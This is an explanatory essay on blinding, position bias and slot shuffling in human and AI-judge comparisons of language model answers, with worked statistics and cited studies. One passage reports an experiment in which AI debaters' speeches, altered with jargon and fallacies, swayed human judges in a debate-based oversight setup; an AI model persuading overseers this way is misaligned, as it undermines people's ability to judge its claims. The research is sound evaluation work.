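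Another experiment with an AI judge had a different result. In *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o showed little preference for its own answers until it saw the names, which raised their win rate by 13 points. Neither number applies to human voters, who have no answers of their own in the contest. But the medical study shows that a judge can consistently favour one source even when the source is hidden.

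### Learning which label is which

Voters can also learn about a model during the session. Dinç, Akay and Ates (2026), in *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, asked three clinicians to score chatbot answers to 40 questions about a childhood bleeding disorder. Letters replaced the models' names but stayed the same for every question, with A for GPT-5.3-mini, B for Gemini 3 Flash and C for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Dinç and colleagues acknowledged that reviewers might infer a model from its style, and described their method as blinding the name but not the style.

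Fixed letters can cause bias even if a reviewer doesn't know which companies are involved. After ten good answers from B, the reviewer may expect the eleventh to be good and read it more generously. B, which was Gemini, got the highest average score, 32.8 out of 35, against 30.6 for C and 30.0 for A. Better answers may explain the whole lead, but the design can't rule out that reviewers' expectations added to it.

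Fixed labels also let voters combine weak clues. Suppose a voter who sees one pair of answers from two models can guess which model wrote which with 60% accuracy. If A and B each refer to the same model for 40 comparisons, and the clues are independent, going with the majority of these guesses will be right about 90% of the time. If software reassigns the labels for every comparison, the voter stays at 60%.

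When Surge AI, a company that runs human evaluations, compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, it randomised the labels "Model A" and "Model B" for each conversation. The software must also randomise which side each model appears on, because changing the labels is not enough if one model always stays on the left.

### Testing whether blinding worked

Few researchers report whether their blinding worked, and many don't report whether they used it. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* reviewed 142 studies, of which 41 reported blinding and 80 gave no information about it. Ye, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, recommend checking whether blinding worked, for instance by asking evaluators whether they could identify the AI's answer.

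Suppose 100 people each vote on a side-by-side comparison of one answer from model X and one from model Y, then guess which answer came from X. If nobody can tell, about 50 will be right, and the number will fall between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. If 62 are right, some voters can probably tell the models apart, because pure guessing would produce a result at least that far from 50 only about 2% of the time.

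Medical researchers measure the size of such a leak with the Bang blinding index, which in its simplest form is

(correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses

The score runs from −1, when everyone is wrong, to 1, when everyone is right, and random guessing gives about 0. With 62 voters right and 38 wrong, it is (62 − 38) / 100 = 0.24. We would expect the same score if 24 voters knew the source and the other 76 guessed, because half of the guessers, 38, would be right by luck, for a total of 62.

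The chiropractic trial *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network* gives 0.30 or less as the general sign of successful blinding. This vote meets that standard, even though there is good evidence that some voters recognised the models. Recognition at that rate may be harmless if voters don't care about the names, but not if the 24 are loyal to one company.

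A result near 50 correct guesses out of 100 doesn't prove that blinding worked. With 55 correct, the index is 0.10, but its margin of error is about 0.2, so nearly 30% of voters may have recognised the model. It takes about 1,600 guesses to reduce the margin to 0.05.

Scores far below chance can also be a sign that voters are telling the sources apart. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, three raters tried to pick the AI-written therapy plan from each of 18 pairs. One was right only once, for an index of −0.89. That rater could evidently distinguish the two kinds of plan but mistook each for the other. A voter who confused two models in this way would credit one with the other's reputation.

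Allowing "don't know" makes the result harder to interpret. If 50 of 100 voters are right, 30 are wrong and 20 don't know, the Bang index is 0.20. An older measure, the James index, treats "don't know" as strong evidence of blinding. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* explains the objection that people who have a suspicion may still answer "don't know" to seem balanced. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back*, one assessor answered "don't know" every time, which looks like ideal blinding on the James index.

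Guesses can also reflect preferences. Suppose voters all believe X is the better model and guess that it wrote the answer they preferred. If X wins 62 of 100 votes, 62 guesses will be right even if nobody recognised X. An analyst can check for this by looking at the 38 people who voted against X. About 24 of them would still identify X correctly if voters recognised it equally often whichever answer they preferred, but none would if voters were only following their preferences.

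The question about the source should come at the end of the session, since voters who expect it may start looking for clues. A separate group could make the guesses instead. That would avoid influencing the votes, but people who are trying to identify a model may notice more than ordinary voters do. None of these tests can detect a preference that comes from mere exposure, because voters with such a preference don't know they are responding to a familiar style.

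### Whether to remove the style

Evaluators can try to prevent recognition by making answers look alike. In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Khan (2026) did this for AI judges by asking for plain text and removing distinctive formatting where possible, but acknowledged that the restriction may change how models express their answers.

Plain text does little to hide a model's identity from software. When Sun and colleagues told four open models to avoid formatting, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Plain text may hide it better from people, who probably rely more on headings and bold type than on the frequency of common words, but this needs to be tested by having people guess.

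The harm from stripping formatting is easiest to see when layout is part of the answer. Suppose a user asks for a comparison of four laptops by price, weight, battery life, screen size and storage. Model X gives a table with 20 values, and model Y writes four paragraphs. Most people could find the lightest laptop faster in the table. If software then strips the formatting, X's table becomes a string of 20 loose values, while Y's paragraphs are unchanged. Y may now win because the evaluator damaged X's answer. The damage can be worse for code, since removing the indentation from a Python program can stop it from running.

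Telling both models in advance to write plain text is fairer, because X can then write paragraphs too. But the vote no longer shows which model gives the more useful answer in normal use, where X would have made a table. Having a third model rewrite both answers adds that model's own style and mistakes. Sun and colleagues' classifier also still identified the model behind 91.4% of paraphrased answers.

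A better compromise is to remove only the clues that don't help the reader. Software can standardise quotation marks, the spacing around dashes, fonts and the speed at which answers appear, while leaving tables, lists and code unchanged. Voters may also give too much weight to attractive formatting, but that is a separate problem from recognising the model.

Evaluators who are still worried about recognition can randomly assign some voters to answers written in plain text from the start, and ask both groups to guess which model wrote each answer. If the plain-text group guesses less accurately and the win rate also changes, recognition may have affected the original votes, but the loss of useful layout could also explain the change. If both groups guess equally well but X does worse without its tables, the tables themselves are the more likely reason people preferred X.

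## Position bias in human voters

Position bias is the tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears. Blinding doesn't prevent it, because position can sway a voter regardless of who wrote the answers. An evaluator can test for it by swapping the two answers and changing nothing else. If a voter picks the left-hand answer both times, they have chosen a different text each time, and position may have decided at least one of the votes.

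### Effects that look similar

Psychologists call the advantage of whatever a person reads first "primacy" and the advantage of whatever they read last "recency". Both depend on reading order, which doesn't always match position. Most English speakers start with the left-hand answer, but some voters start with the shorter one. Either effect can cause position bias. A voter who reads the left answer closely and skims the right one may favour the left, while a voter who remembers the right answer better may favour the right. If a group has many voters of both kinds, its votes can split evenly between left and right even though many individual votes depend on the order.

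Anchoring is the tendency to judge later information against the first information received. Suppose a user asks what a roof repair should cost and gets answers of $4,000 and $900. A voter who reads the $4,000 answer first may find $900 implausibly cheap, while a voter who reads the $900 answer first may find $4,000 outrageous. Anchoring produces position bias here, but the effect depends on the content of the first answer, so it may be strong for one prompt and absent for the next.

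An anchor can also come from outside the pair. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, asked 77 crowdworkers to score chatbot replies for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. Forty-one of them also saw a reference reply with a score of 100. This group gave scores closer to 100 than the other 36 did, and its members generally agreed more with one another. The shared anchor may have produced this higher agreement, which evaluators often take as a sign of good data.

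Carry-over is the effect of earlier comparisons on the current one. A voter who has just read two terrible answers may be easy to please, and a voter who has chosen left four times in a row may feel they should choose right next. Carry-over doesn't have to favour either slot overall.

### When position should matter most

Position affects more votes when the two answers are close in quality. Suppose being on the right adds 0.17 to an answer's log-odds of winning, or about 30 points on the arena scale. If two answers are equally good, each wins about 54% of votes on the right and 46% on the left, a difference of roughly 8 percentage points. An answer that would win 88% of votes without position bias wins about 90% on the right and 86% on the left, a difference of only about 4 percentage points.

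Position should also matter more when answers are long. At 240 words a minute, two 600-word answers take five minutes to read, so by the end the voter may only vaguely remember how the first one began. Some voters will skim the second answer, or skip it once the first seems good enough. When both answers are short, voters can easily read them in full and reread either one.

When voters hear answers one after the other, as in a spoken debate or an audio test, they can't easily go back to the first answer and must compare the second with their memory of it. Showing the answers side by side reduces this problem, although reading two long answers on a phone may be nearly as sequential as listening.

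### Three ways to measure it

The simplest measure of position bias is the share of votes that each slot wins. If software assigns answers to two slots at random and voters have no position bias, each slot should win about half of the votes that aren't ties. This is true even if one model is much better, because its answers appear in each slot about half the time. With four slots, each should win about 25%. An evaluator needs about 4,900 votes for an 80% chance of detecting a bias as small as a true split of 52% to 48%.

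In a swap test, the same voter judges the same pair twice, with the answers in opposite slots. Suppose a panel does this for 100 pairs. Voters choose the same answer both times for 80 pairs, the left slot both times for 14, and the right slot both times for 6. Left then wins 108 of the 200 votes (54%) and right wins 92 (46%). The 8-point gap reflects only the net lean toward the left, because the 6 pairs that favored the right slot offset 6 of the 14 that favored the left. Comparing the two verdicts on each pair also shows that 20% of the pairs had inconsistent verdicts.

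When voters see a pair again with the order swapped, they may choose a different answer because of position bias or for no particular reason. Someone who flips a coin for every vote will choose the same slot twice on half of the pairs, even without position bias. An evaluator can estimate this noise by showing some pairs twice in the same order. If voters reverse themselves on 12% of those pairs and on 20% of the swapped ones, position bias probably explains only part of the 20%. The two showings need to be far enough apart that voters don't remember their first choice.

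Evaluators can also check each annotator separately by counting how often that person chose the left answer. An unbiased annotator who casts 100 votes on randomly ordered pairs will choose left about 50 times, but rarely exactly 50. The usual test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

A voter with no side preference would split 100 votes at least as unevenly as 60 to 40, in either direction, 5.7% of the time by exact calculation. A count of 60 lefts therefore falls just short of significance at the usual 5% threshold, while 61 lefts is significant, at 3.5%. A common approximation based on the bell curve gives 4.6% for 60 lefts, so two analysts using different tests could disagree about whether to exclude the same person. Evaluators should choose the test before they see the votes.

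### Screening annotators for a slot preference

Some evaluators, including those in *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation*, discard every vote from annotators who fail such a test. At a 5% threshold, this excludes about one unbiased annotator in twenty. With 100 votes each, the exact rate is 3.5%, because the number of left votes has to be a whole number, and it gets closer to 5% as the number of votes grows. Even at 3.5%, a panel of 20 unbiased annotators has about a 51% chance of losing at least one.

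The test also misses many biased annotators. Someone who chooses left 60% of the time in the long run has only a 46% chance of failing it after 100 votes. For someone who chooses left 55% of the time, the chance is about 13%. An annotator who alternates between left and right without reading the answers will pass with exactly 50 votes for each side.

How much screening helps depends on how the bias is spread across the panel. Suppose the left-hand answer wins 54% of a panel's votes. If every annotator slightly favors the left, the test will find few of them. The same 54% could also come from 8% of annotators always choosing left while the rest have no lean, and removing that 8% would eliminate the bias.

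A stricter threshold suits the second situation better. At 0.1%, an annotator with 100 votes is excluded only if they choose the same slot at least 67 times. Fewer than one in a thousand unbiased annotators would be excluded, but someone who chooses left 75% of the time would have about a 97% chance of exclusion. An evaluator can then check borderline annotators with repeated pairs or questions that have an obvious answer, instead of discarding their votes.

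### PRISM-X

One of the clearest measurements of position bias in people comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots. In September 2025, 530 participants from 52 countries compared four models without knowing which was which. They had been invited back from PRISM, a 2023 project in which 1,500 people rated language model answers.

The first model was an ordinary version of Llama, Meta's open language model. The second was trained further on the ratings of all the PRISM participants, and the third was trained in a way that also took account of the participant's own ratings. The fourth received a description of the participant in its instructions. Each participant completed four trials, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In every trial, software put the models in random positions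 on the screen and gave them new anonymous names such as "Model A", so participants could not learn which name or position belonged to which model.

In each trial, the participant wrote one prompt, which all four models answered. The participant picked a favourite, chatted with all four models in separate panels for at least two minutes, and then ranked the four conversations. The position results come from these rankings.

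If position had no effect, each slot would take 25% of the top ranks. The actual shares, in order across the screen, were 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6%. With roughly 2,000 trials, chance would typically move a slot's share by up to 2 points either way. Only the last slot had a statistically significant advantage over the first, with an odds ratio of 1.19 (28.6 divided by 24.1 is about 1.19) and a p-value of 0.006.

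That effect is small but not negligible. A ratio of 1.19 is about 0.17 in log-odds, the same size as the slot bonus in the earlier example. If it carried over to a vote with two slots, an answer in the favoured slot would win about 54% of votes against an equally good rival. But applying a result from four panels to two is a guess. The last of four panels may benefit from being at the edge of the screen or from being the one people visited most recently, and a pair has no middle panels.

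Kirk and colleagues suggest that the preference for one side fits known differences in how people who read from left to right look at a screen. Repeating the experiment with people who mostly read Arabic, Hebrew or Urdu could test this. If the explanation is right, their preference should weaken or switch sides.

The researchers also ran the experiment with simulated users, giving GPT-4o each participant's demographic details and written preferences and having it play that person. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked them. It ranked the conversation in the first slot highest 33.8% of the time and the one in the last slot highest 15.0% of the time. In the other version, GPT-4o held its own conversations with the models before ranking them, and the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%.

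The simulated users were therefore biased towards the opposite end from the humans, and far more strongly. In the second version, the winner was over six times as likely to be in the first slot as in the last. Yet that version produced the same ranking of the four models as the humans did, and the first version only swapped the top two, which were also close in the human ranking. The random order had spread the bias across all the models, so comparing only the final rankings would not have revealed it.

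### Other human votes

Released data from human annotators can provide slot shares without a new experiment, but only if the models were equally likely to appear in each slot. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published preferences from paid annotators at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Three to five annotators judged most pairs on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for an ordinary tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair.

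Response 2 won 41.6% of the pairs and Response 1 won 36.5%. The rest averaged out to no preference. Excluding those ties, Response 2 won 53.3% of about 7,100 pairs, which is too large a lean to be chance. Most of the lean came from "slightly better" verdicts, where Response 2 won 18.5% of all pairs and Response 1 won 14.8%, a split of about 56 to 44. For stronger preferences, the split was about 52 to 48.

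Position bias should produce this pattern, but Wang and colleagues couldn't rule out that stronger models had written more of the answers in the second slot. The annotators' separate helpfulness scores showed a similar lean, with Response 2 scoring higher in 39.3% of pairs and Response 1 in 33.9%. Better answers in the second slot would explain that lean, but so would position bias, because annotators could see both answers when they gave the scores.

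*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a set of comparisons in seven languages, reports a lean in the other direction. Human annotators preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of judgements that weren't ties, on every criterion except safety. This lean is larger than the one in the Scale AI data, but it would be evidence of position bias only if the slots were random or balanced. Each prompt had answers from the same five models, paired in every possible way, so if a strong model usually appeared as A, its quality could explain the lead.

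Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, tested human voters for position bias while comparing 30 language models in ten Indian languages. Annotators worked on smartphones and recorded a spoken reason for each choice. The app hid the models' names and showed each model equally often as A and as B. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs, nearly 2,000, with the answers swapped. The human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average and showed no bias towards A or B.

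This is reassuring, but each verdict was the majority vote of three annotators, which hides much of the inconsistency in individual votes. Suppose each annotator independently has an 88% chance of choosing the answer that most people prefer. A single annotator would then give the same verdict on two showings 79% of the time, and a majority of three would do so 92% of the time. The result in *PARIKSHA* could therefore have come from annotators who were individually quite inconsistent. The lack of a lean toward either position is the stronger finding, because a majority vote wouldn't remove a bias that most annotators shared.

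Having to give reasons aloud may also have reduced position bias, because voters find it harder to pick a slot without reading the answers when they must then explain the choice. Visitors to a public arena don't have to explain their votes, so their bias could be larger.

### Where people show larger effects

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger position effect among people choosing between code completions. It describes a free tool that shows programmers two completions for the code they are typing, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top one, pressing Shift and Tab accepts the bottom one, and anyone who likes neither can keep typing. The tool counts each acceptance as a vote. It waits until both completions are ready and puts them in random order.

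Users accepted the top completion 86% of the time. The order was random, so differences in model quality can't explain this. If some users always took the top completion and the rest chose purely on merit, the first group would have to make up 72% of users.

Chi and colleagues concluded that users weren't just automatically pressing the easier key, because they took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top completion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one. But 6 seconds is long enough to read one short completion and accept it without looking at the other. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) reports a median completion length of 108 characters in a sample of the platform's data. A programmer in the middle of a task has little reason to read the second completion if the first one works.

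The top completion won about six times as often as the bottom one. The simulated users who held their own conversations in *PRISM-X* chose the first slot over the last by roughly the same ratio. People can therefore be as sensitive to position as an AI judge when one choice takes less effort than the other. Ordinary side-by-side voting sites avoid part of this problem by making the buttons for both answers equally easy to reach and asking for a judgement as a separate step.

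Order may also matter when people read arguments in sequence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Readers had to read the six speeches in order and spend a minimum time on each before choosing a side. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won most verdicts in both arrangements, about 63% in one and 59% in the other.

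The researchers also altered some speeches to make them more persuasive without adding evidence, for example by using jargon or logical fallacies. Readers chose the altered side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second.

These differences look much larger than the one in *PRISM-X*, but the debates came from only four stories. The side accusing the real culprit always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two. If the clues pointed to the right person in the first two stories and to the wrong person in the others, readers would be more accurate when that side spoke first, even if order had no effect. The researchers could separate the effect of order from the effect of the clues by running every story in both orders.

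Long lists create a different problem, because people may never look at most of the options. In the Music Lab experiments, published in 2006, participants could listen to and download any of 48 unfamiliar songs. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants sampled about four songs on average. In one experiment, participants saw the songs in a randomly arranged grid, with the number of earlier downloads for each song. In another, they saw a list with the most downloaded songs at the top. Downloads were more unequal and less predictable with the ordered list.

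A place at the top probably helped a song get noticed, but it also showed people that the song was popular, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of position. They also aren't a good guide to the size of that effect in a vote between two answers, because a voter can read both answers, while a person who sees 48 songs has to ignore most of them.

### Why figures for AI judges don't apply to people

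Most published figures on position bias concern AI judges and can't be assumed to hold for people. AI judges are easier to test because a researcher can quickly show one thousands of pairs in both orders, and it won't remember the first showing. A person takes minutes to judge a pair and may recognise it the second time.

AI judges differ in which slot they favour. In early tests, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that GPT-4 tended to prefer the first answer and ChatGPT the second. The AI annotators in *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) also leaned towards the second slot. They agreed with human preferences 63.0% of the time when the human-preferred answer came first and 69.3% when it came second.

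The size of the effect varies just as widely. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports swap tests on three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model. The largest chose the same slot in both orders for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The middle size chose the same slot for 21% of pairs, and the smallest for 56%. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve AI judges on their own comparisons, and on average the first slot won in both orders for 15.0% of pairs and the second slot for 4.2%. The first slot won both times in 45.7% of pairs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, but in 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 slightly favoured the second slot.

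A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describes position bias in AI judges as strongest when the answers are close in quality. People seem to share this pattern, since the Scale AI annotators' lean was larger among their "slightly better" verdicts. Some automated judges, such as the reward models that Mittal and colleagues included, can't have a position bias because their scores don't depend on the order of the answers.

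Comparisons between people and AI judges can also mix two kinds of measurement. Wang and colleagues describe their 5.1-point gap between the slots as small compared with the 25% to 75% reported for GPT-4 and Claude as judges. The human figure is the difference between the two slots' shares of votes, so annotators who favour the first slot cancel out those who favour the second. The AI figures come from swap tests, which count the pairs where the judge picked the same slot in both orders. A fair comparison would show people and AI judges the same pairs in both orders and report the same measure for each.

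## What shuffling corrects and what it does not

Shuffling changes which model benefits from voters' preference for a position, but it doesn't weaken that preference. If a coin flip decides which model's answer goes on the left, each model gets the advantage about half the time, so most of the effect on the win rate cancels out.

### Three ways to assign the slots

Under random assignment, software flips a virtual coin for each comparison to decide which model's answer goes first. This takes almost no effort and works even when the number of voters isn't known in advance, but the split can come out uneven. In 100 comparisons, a model could easily go first 57 times.

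Counterbalancing sets the totals in advance, so each model goes first in exactly 50 of the 100 comparisons and chance decides only which 50. The evaluator has to plan the comparisons beforehand, and the balance breaks if voters quit halfway or the evaluator discards some votes. Strict alternation would also balance the totals, but an attentive voter could spot the pattern.

The most thorough method is to show every pair in both orders. Each pair then needs two votes, so 1,000 votes cover 500 prompts instead of 1,000. If most pairs have a clear winner, the second vote mostly repeats the first, and the margin of error is closer to that of 500 votes (4.4 percentage points) than that of 1,000 (3.1 points). A voter who judges both orders may also remember the first verdict. Showing the swapped pair to a different voter avoids this, but then a changed verdict may only reflect different tastes.

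AI judges therefore often see both orders, while people usually see one. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), AI judges compared each pair of coding answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. The six human annotators saw each pair once, and each needed about an hour for 12 comparisons. The paper says the order was randomised for half of the human assignments. This could mean that the answers were swapped in half of the assignments, which would make the design counterbalanced, or that the other half all kept one fixed order, in which case the same model went first about 75% of the time. The ambiguity matters little in a small study that checked AI judges against people, but a ranking of models would need to report which method was used.

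Larger human evaluations commonly use a single random order for each pair of answers. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, describes evaluations of 800 samples by about 65 annotators, with the two answers shuffled each time.

All three methods need software that records which model's answer appeared in which position. If the software shuffles the answers but credits every left-hand vote to the same model, the result will come out near 50% even when voters strongly prefer one model. This bug is easy to miss because the models appear to be evenly matched.

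### Adding the slot to the formula

The Bradley-Terry model can include a slot in much the same way as a label. Write h for the bonus, in log-odds, that an answer gets from being in the first slot. When model i goes first,

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(sᵢ − sⱼ) + h]))

When model j goes first, j gets the bonus instead, so h changes sign:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(sᵢ − sⱼ) − h]))

Suppose voters would choose A over B 60% of the time if position had no effect, which is log-odds of 0.405, and that being shown first adds 0.3 to an answer's log-odds. When A goes first, its log-odds are 0.705 and it wins 66.9% of votes. When it goes second, they are 0.105 and it wins 52.6%. If A goes first half the time, it wins 59.8% on average.

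An evaluator who always put A first would report 66.9%, which is 6.9 points too high. Shuffling cuts the error to 0.2 points. Some error remains because the S-shaped curve flattens as it approaches 100%, so the bonus for going first raises A's result by 6.9 points when A is first but lowers it by 7.4 when A is second.

With a larger slot bonus, the average falls further below the true preference. The table gives A's win rates for four sizes of bonus. The smallest, 0.17, is about equal to the advantage in the human experiment *PRISM-X*. The largest, 1.8, is roughly the bonus that would give the top completion its 86% share in Copilot Arena if the two completions were equally good.

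| First-slot bonus | A goes first (true preference 60%) | A goes second (true preference 60%) | Average (true preference 60%) | Average (true preference 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 64.0% | 55.9% | 59.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.3 | 66.9% | 52.6% | 59.8% | 79.6% |
| 1.0 | 80.3% | 35.6% | 57.9% | 75.6% |
| 1.8 | 90.1% | 19.9% | 55.0% | 67.9% |

For a bonus of the size in *PRISM-X*, averaging is good enough for nearly any purpose. With a bonus of 1.8, the preferred answer still wins on average, but a true preference of 80% appears as 68%.

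### A new draw for each comparison

Software can randomly assign the answers to sides for every comparison or only once per session. Both count as random assignment, but assigning sides once per session tends to leave a much larger chance imbalance in how often each model appears on each side.

If ten voters each complete one session of the same length, and a coin flip decides which slot A keeps for each whole session, the split will be 7 to 3 or more uneven, in either direction, 34% of the time. With the same voters and answers, A's expected win rate with the 0.3 bonus is 62.6% (0.7 × 66.9% + 0.3 × 52.6%) if it goes first in seven sessions, and 56.9% if it goes first in only three.

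Drawing the answer order only once per session adds error that longer sessions don't remove. With ten sessions of 40 comparisons, the evaluator has 400 votes. A new draw for each comparison gives a margin of error of about 4.8 points. One draw per session gives about 6.5 points, as if there were only 219 votes. Lengthening every session to 400 comparisons would cut the first margin to 1.5 points but the second only to 4.7, because there would still be just ten coin flips.

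An evaluator could counterbalance the sessions instead, with A first in five and second in five. That makes the split even, but the five voters who see A first may be the ones who like its style. When the slots change within a session, each voter sees A in both places, so differences in taste between voters aren't mistaken for an effect of the slot. Keeping the order fixed within a session also lets voters learn which slot holds which model.

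Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SIPO*, a paper on image and video generators, randomly drew a new left-right order for every pair, partly to stop annotators from associating a model with a position. *Pearmut* draws the order less often, by default once per translated document. For 100 documents of ten passages each, that gives 100 draws for 1,000 passages, which is usually plenty.

Individual verdicts are less reliable when several voters share a draw. Suppose three people judge two equally good answers by majority vote. With a bonus of 0.3, each person picks the first answer 57% of the time. If all three see the same arrangement, the majority picks the first answer 61% of the time, so majority voting increases the position bias. If each voter gets a separate draw, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. Over many pairs, shared draws still balance out between the models.

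### Shuffling the sequence

Shuffling slots randomizes which answer is on the left, while shuffling the sequence randomizes the order in which a voter sees the comparisons. Suppose a voter judges 30 comparisons of A with B, then 30 of A with C. Even if A is on the left half the time, every comparison with C comes after half an hour of practice and 30 answers from B. If B's answers were terrible, C's may seem impressive. The voter may also be more tired by then, and shuffling the sequence would spread the effect of fatigue over both opponents.

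Boubdir and colleagues always shuffled the answers between slots, but they used a random order of prompts only as a baseline. They wanted to know whether showing annotators the pairs with the most different answers first would lead to fewer early ties, so that an evaluator could stop sooner.

Randomizing the order of comparisons helps most when voters get different orders. If everyone follows the same random list, the same comparison comes last for everyone. Yang and colleagues split 12 annotators into three groups, and each group judged all 200 comparisons in its own random order. A comparison near the end for one group would usually come earlier for at least one of the others.

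Shuffling the sequence has drawbacks that shuffling slots doesn't. Annotators have to jump from a legal question to a poem to a code bug, and may judge each more slowly than if similar items were grouped together. Some material also makes sense only in order, such as the passages of a translated document. *Pearmut* has a mode in which the evaluator sets the sequence while software still shuffles the models. Nobody can shuffle the sequence on a public arena, because visitors decide what to ask next.

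### What balance cannot restore

The slot bonus describes voters who read both answers and get a nudge from position. Some choices may ignore the answers altogether. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, give an example about AI judges, and the arithmetic is the same for people. Suppose 80% of choices simply go to the first slot, and the remaining 20% depend on the content and favour answer A 90% of the time. A then wins 98% of votes when it goes first and 18% when it goes second. The balanced result is

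0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

The choices that depended on the answers favoured A by nine to one, even though the overall result looks like a near-tie. Balancing the slots split the other 80% evenly between A and B, but it couldn't show what those voters would have chosen if they had read both answers.

A careful panel with a mild preference for A could also produce 58%. The difference matters to someone choosing a model, who might reasonably take the cheaper one if the answers were nearly equal but not if readers strongly preferred A. Publishing the win rate for each order would separate the two cases, because the careful panel would choose A 58% of the time in both orders, unless the position-driven choices were split evenly between the first and second slots. A would then win 58% in either order with both panels, and the evaluator would need to look at individual voters' records or run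 a swap test to find the problem.

If q is the share of choices that follow position and w is A's win rate among the rest, the balanced result is

observed win rate = 0.5q + (1 − q)w

An analyst who knows q can solve for w. In the example, 58% is 8 points above an even split, and dividing 8 by 0.2 gives 40, so w is 90%. But the division magnifies any error. If q were really 70%, w would be only 77%. With 400 votes, a margin of error of about 5 points in the vote share becomes about 24 points in w. Detecting a 58% preference also takes about 300 votes, while about a dozen are usually enough to detect a 90% preference.

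Even when the slots are perfectly balanced, position can also distort a ranking if it affects some comparisons more than others. Suppose A and C each face B. Careful readers prefer A to B 90% of the time and C to B 70% of the time. A's prompts call for long answers that few voters finish, so 80% of the votes in A's comparisons follow position, compared with 20% in C's. A then wins 58% of its votes and C wins 66%, although A is the stronger model.

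*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed data from Laurito and colleagues in which AI judges chose between human-written and model-written descriptions, shown in both orders. In 27 runs that recorded position, position decided the choice on between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position on 72% of the items that included its own product descriptions, but on only 26% of those with other models' descriptions. Its own descriptions therefore seemed about 20 points less popular with it than the other models' descriptions, but they were about 2 points more popular among items where it chose the same text in both orders.

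Position effects appear much weaker in ordinary side-by-side votes by humans, so compression this severe is probably rare there. Copilot Arena may be an exception. If 72% of its users always chose the top completion, a completion that everyone else preferred 90% of the time would win only 61% of votes when shown on top half the time.

Balancing the slots also can't stop position from creating a false link between a voter's choices on different questions. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators saw an AI answer beside a real one from a question-and-answer site, in random order. On the same page, they chose which looked more human and which they would rather endorse. If these two judgements were unrelated, a careful annotator would pick the same answer for both half the time. But if one annotator in ten always clicked the left answer for both questions, the choices would match 55%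 of the time overall, and people would seem to prefer answers because they looked human. Shuffling would keep each question's win rate fair but would not remove this false link.

### Estimating the slot effect instead

An analyst who knows where each answer appeared can estimate the slot effect along with the models' strengths. Statisticians worked this out long before language models, mainly for taste tests, in which people may prefer whatever they try first, and for sport, where the home team has an advantage. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give a version that Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver proposed in 1977:

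P(i beats j when i goes first) = γπᵢ / (γπᵢ + πⱼ)

πᵢ is exp(sᵢ) and γ is exp(h), so this is the earlier formula in another notation. A bonus of h = 0.3 makes γ about 1.35. Fitting the formula means finding values that make the expected number of wins match the actual number, both for each language model and for the first slot.

An analyst can correct for the unlucky 7 to 3 split without collecting more votes. Suppose A wins 187 of the 280 comparisons where it goes first and 63 of the 120 where it goes second, for an overall win rate of 62.5%. Its log-odds of winning are 0.699 when first and 0.100 when second. Their average, 0.399, corresponds to a win rate of 59.9%, almost exactly the true 60%. Half their difference, 0.299, is the estimated slot bonus.

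*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) describes how to test whether the slot affects the votes. The analyst fits the formula with and without the slot term and measures how much the term improves the fit. If the slot had no effect, an improvement as large as the one in these 400 votes would occur about 0.7% of the time.

Bradley also warns that balancing the order isn't "exactly right". In the first example, averaging the two orders gives 59.8%, while estimating the bonus from the same results would give 60%. This gap depends on how the slot effect enters the formula. In an earlier version by Beaver and D. V. Gokhale, being first adds a fixed amount to the probability for a given pair and being second subtracts the same amount, so a plain average of the two orders is correct. Bradley prefers to multiply the strength, as Davidson and Beaver do, because adding too much could push a probability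 above 100%.

Estimating the slot bonus also has limits. If A always appears first against B, their votes alone can't separate A's strength from the bonus. If the first slot wins every comparison, the best-fitting bonus is infinite, and the votes contain no information about the answers.

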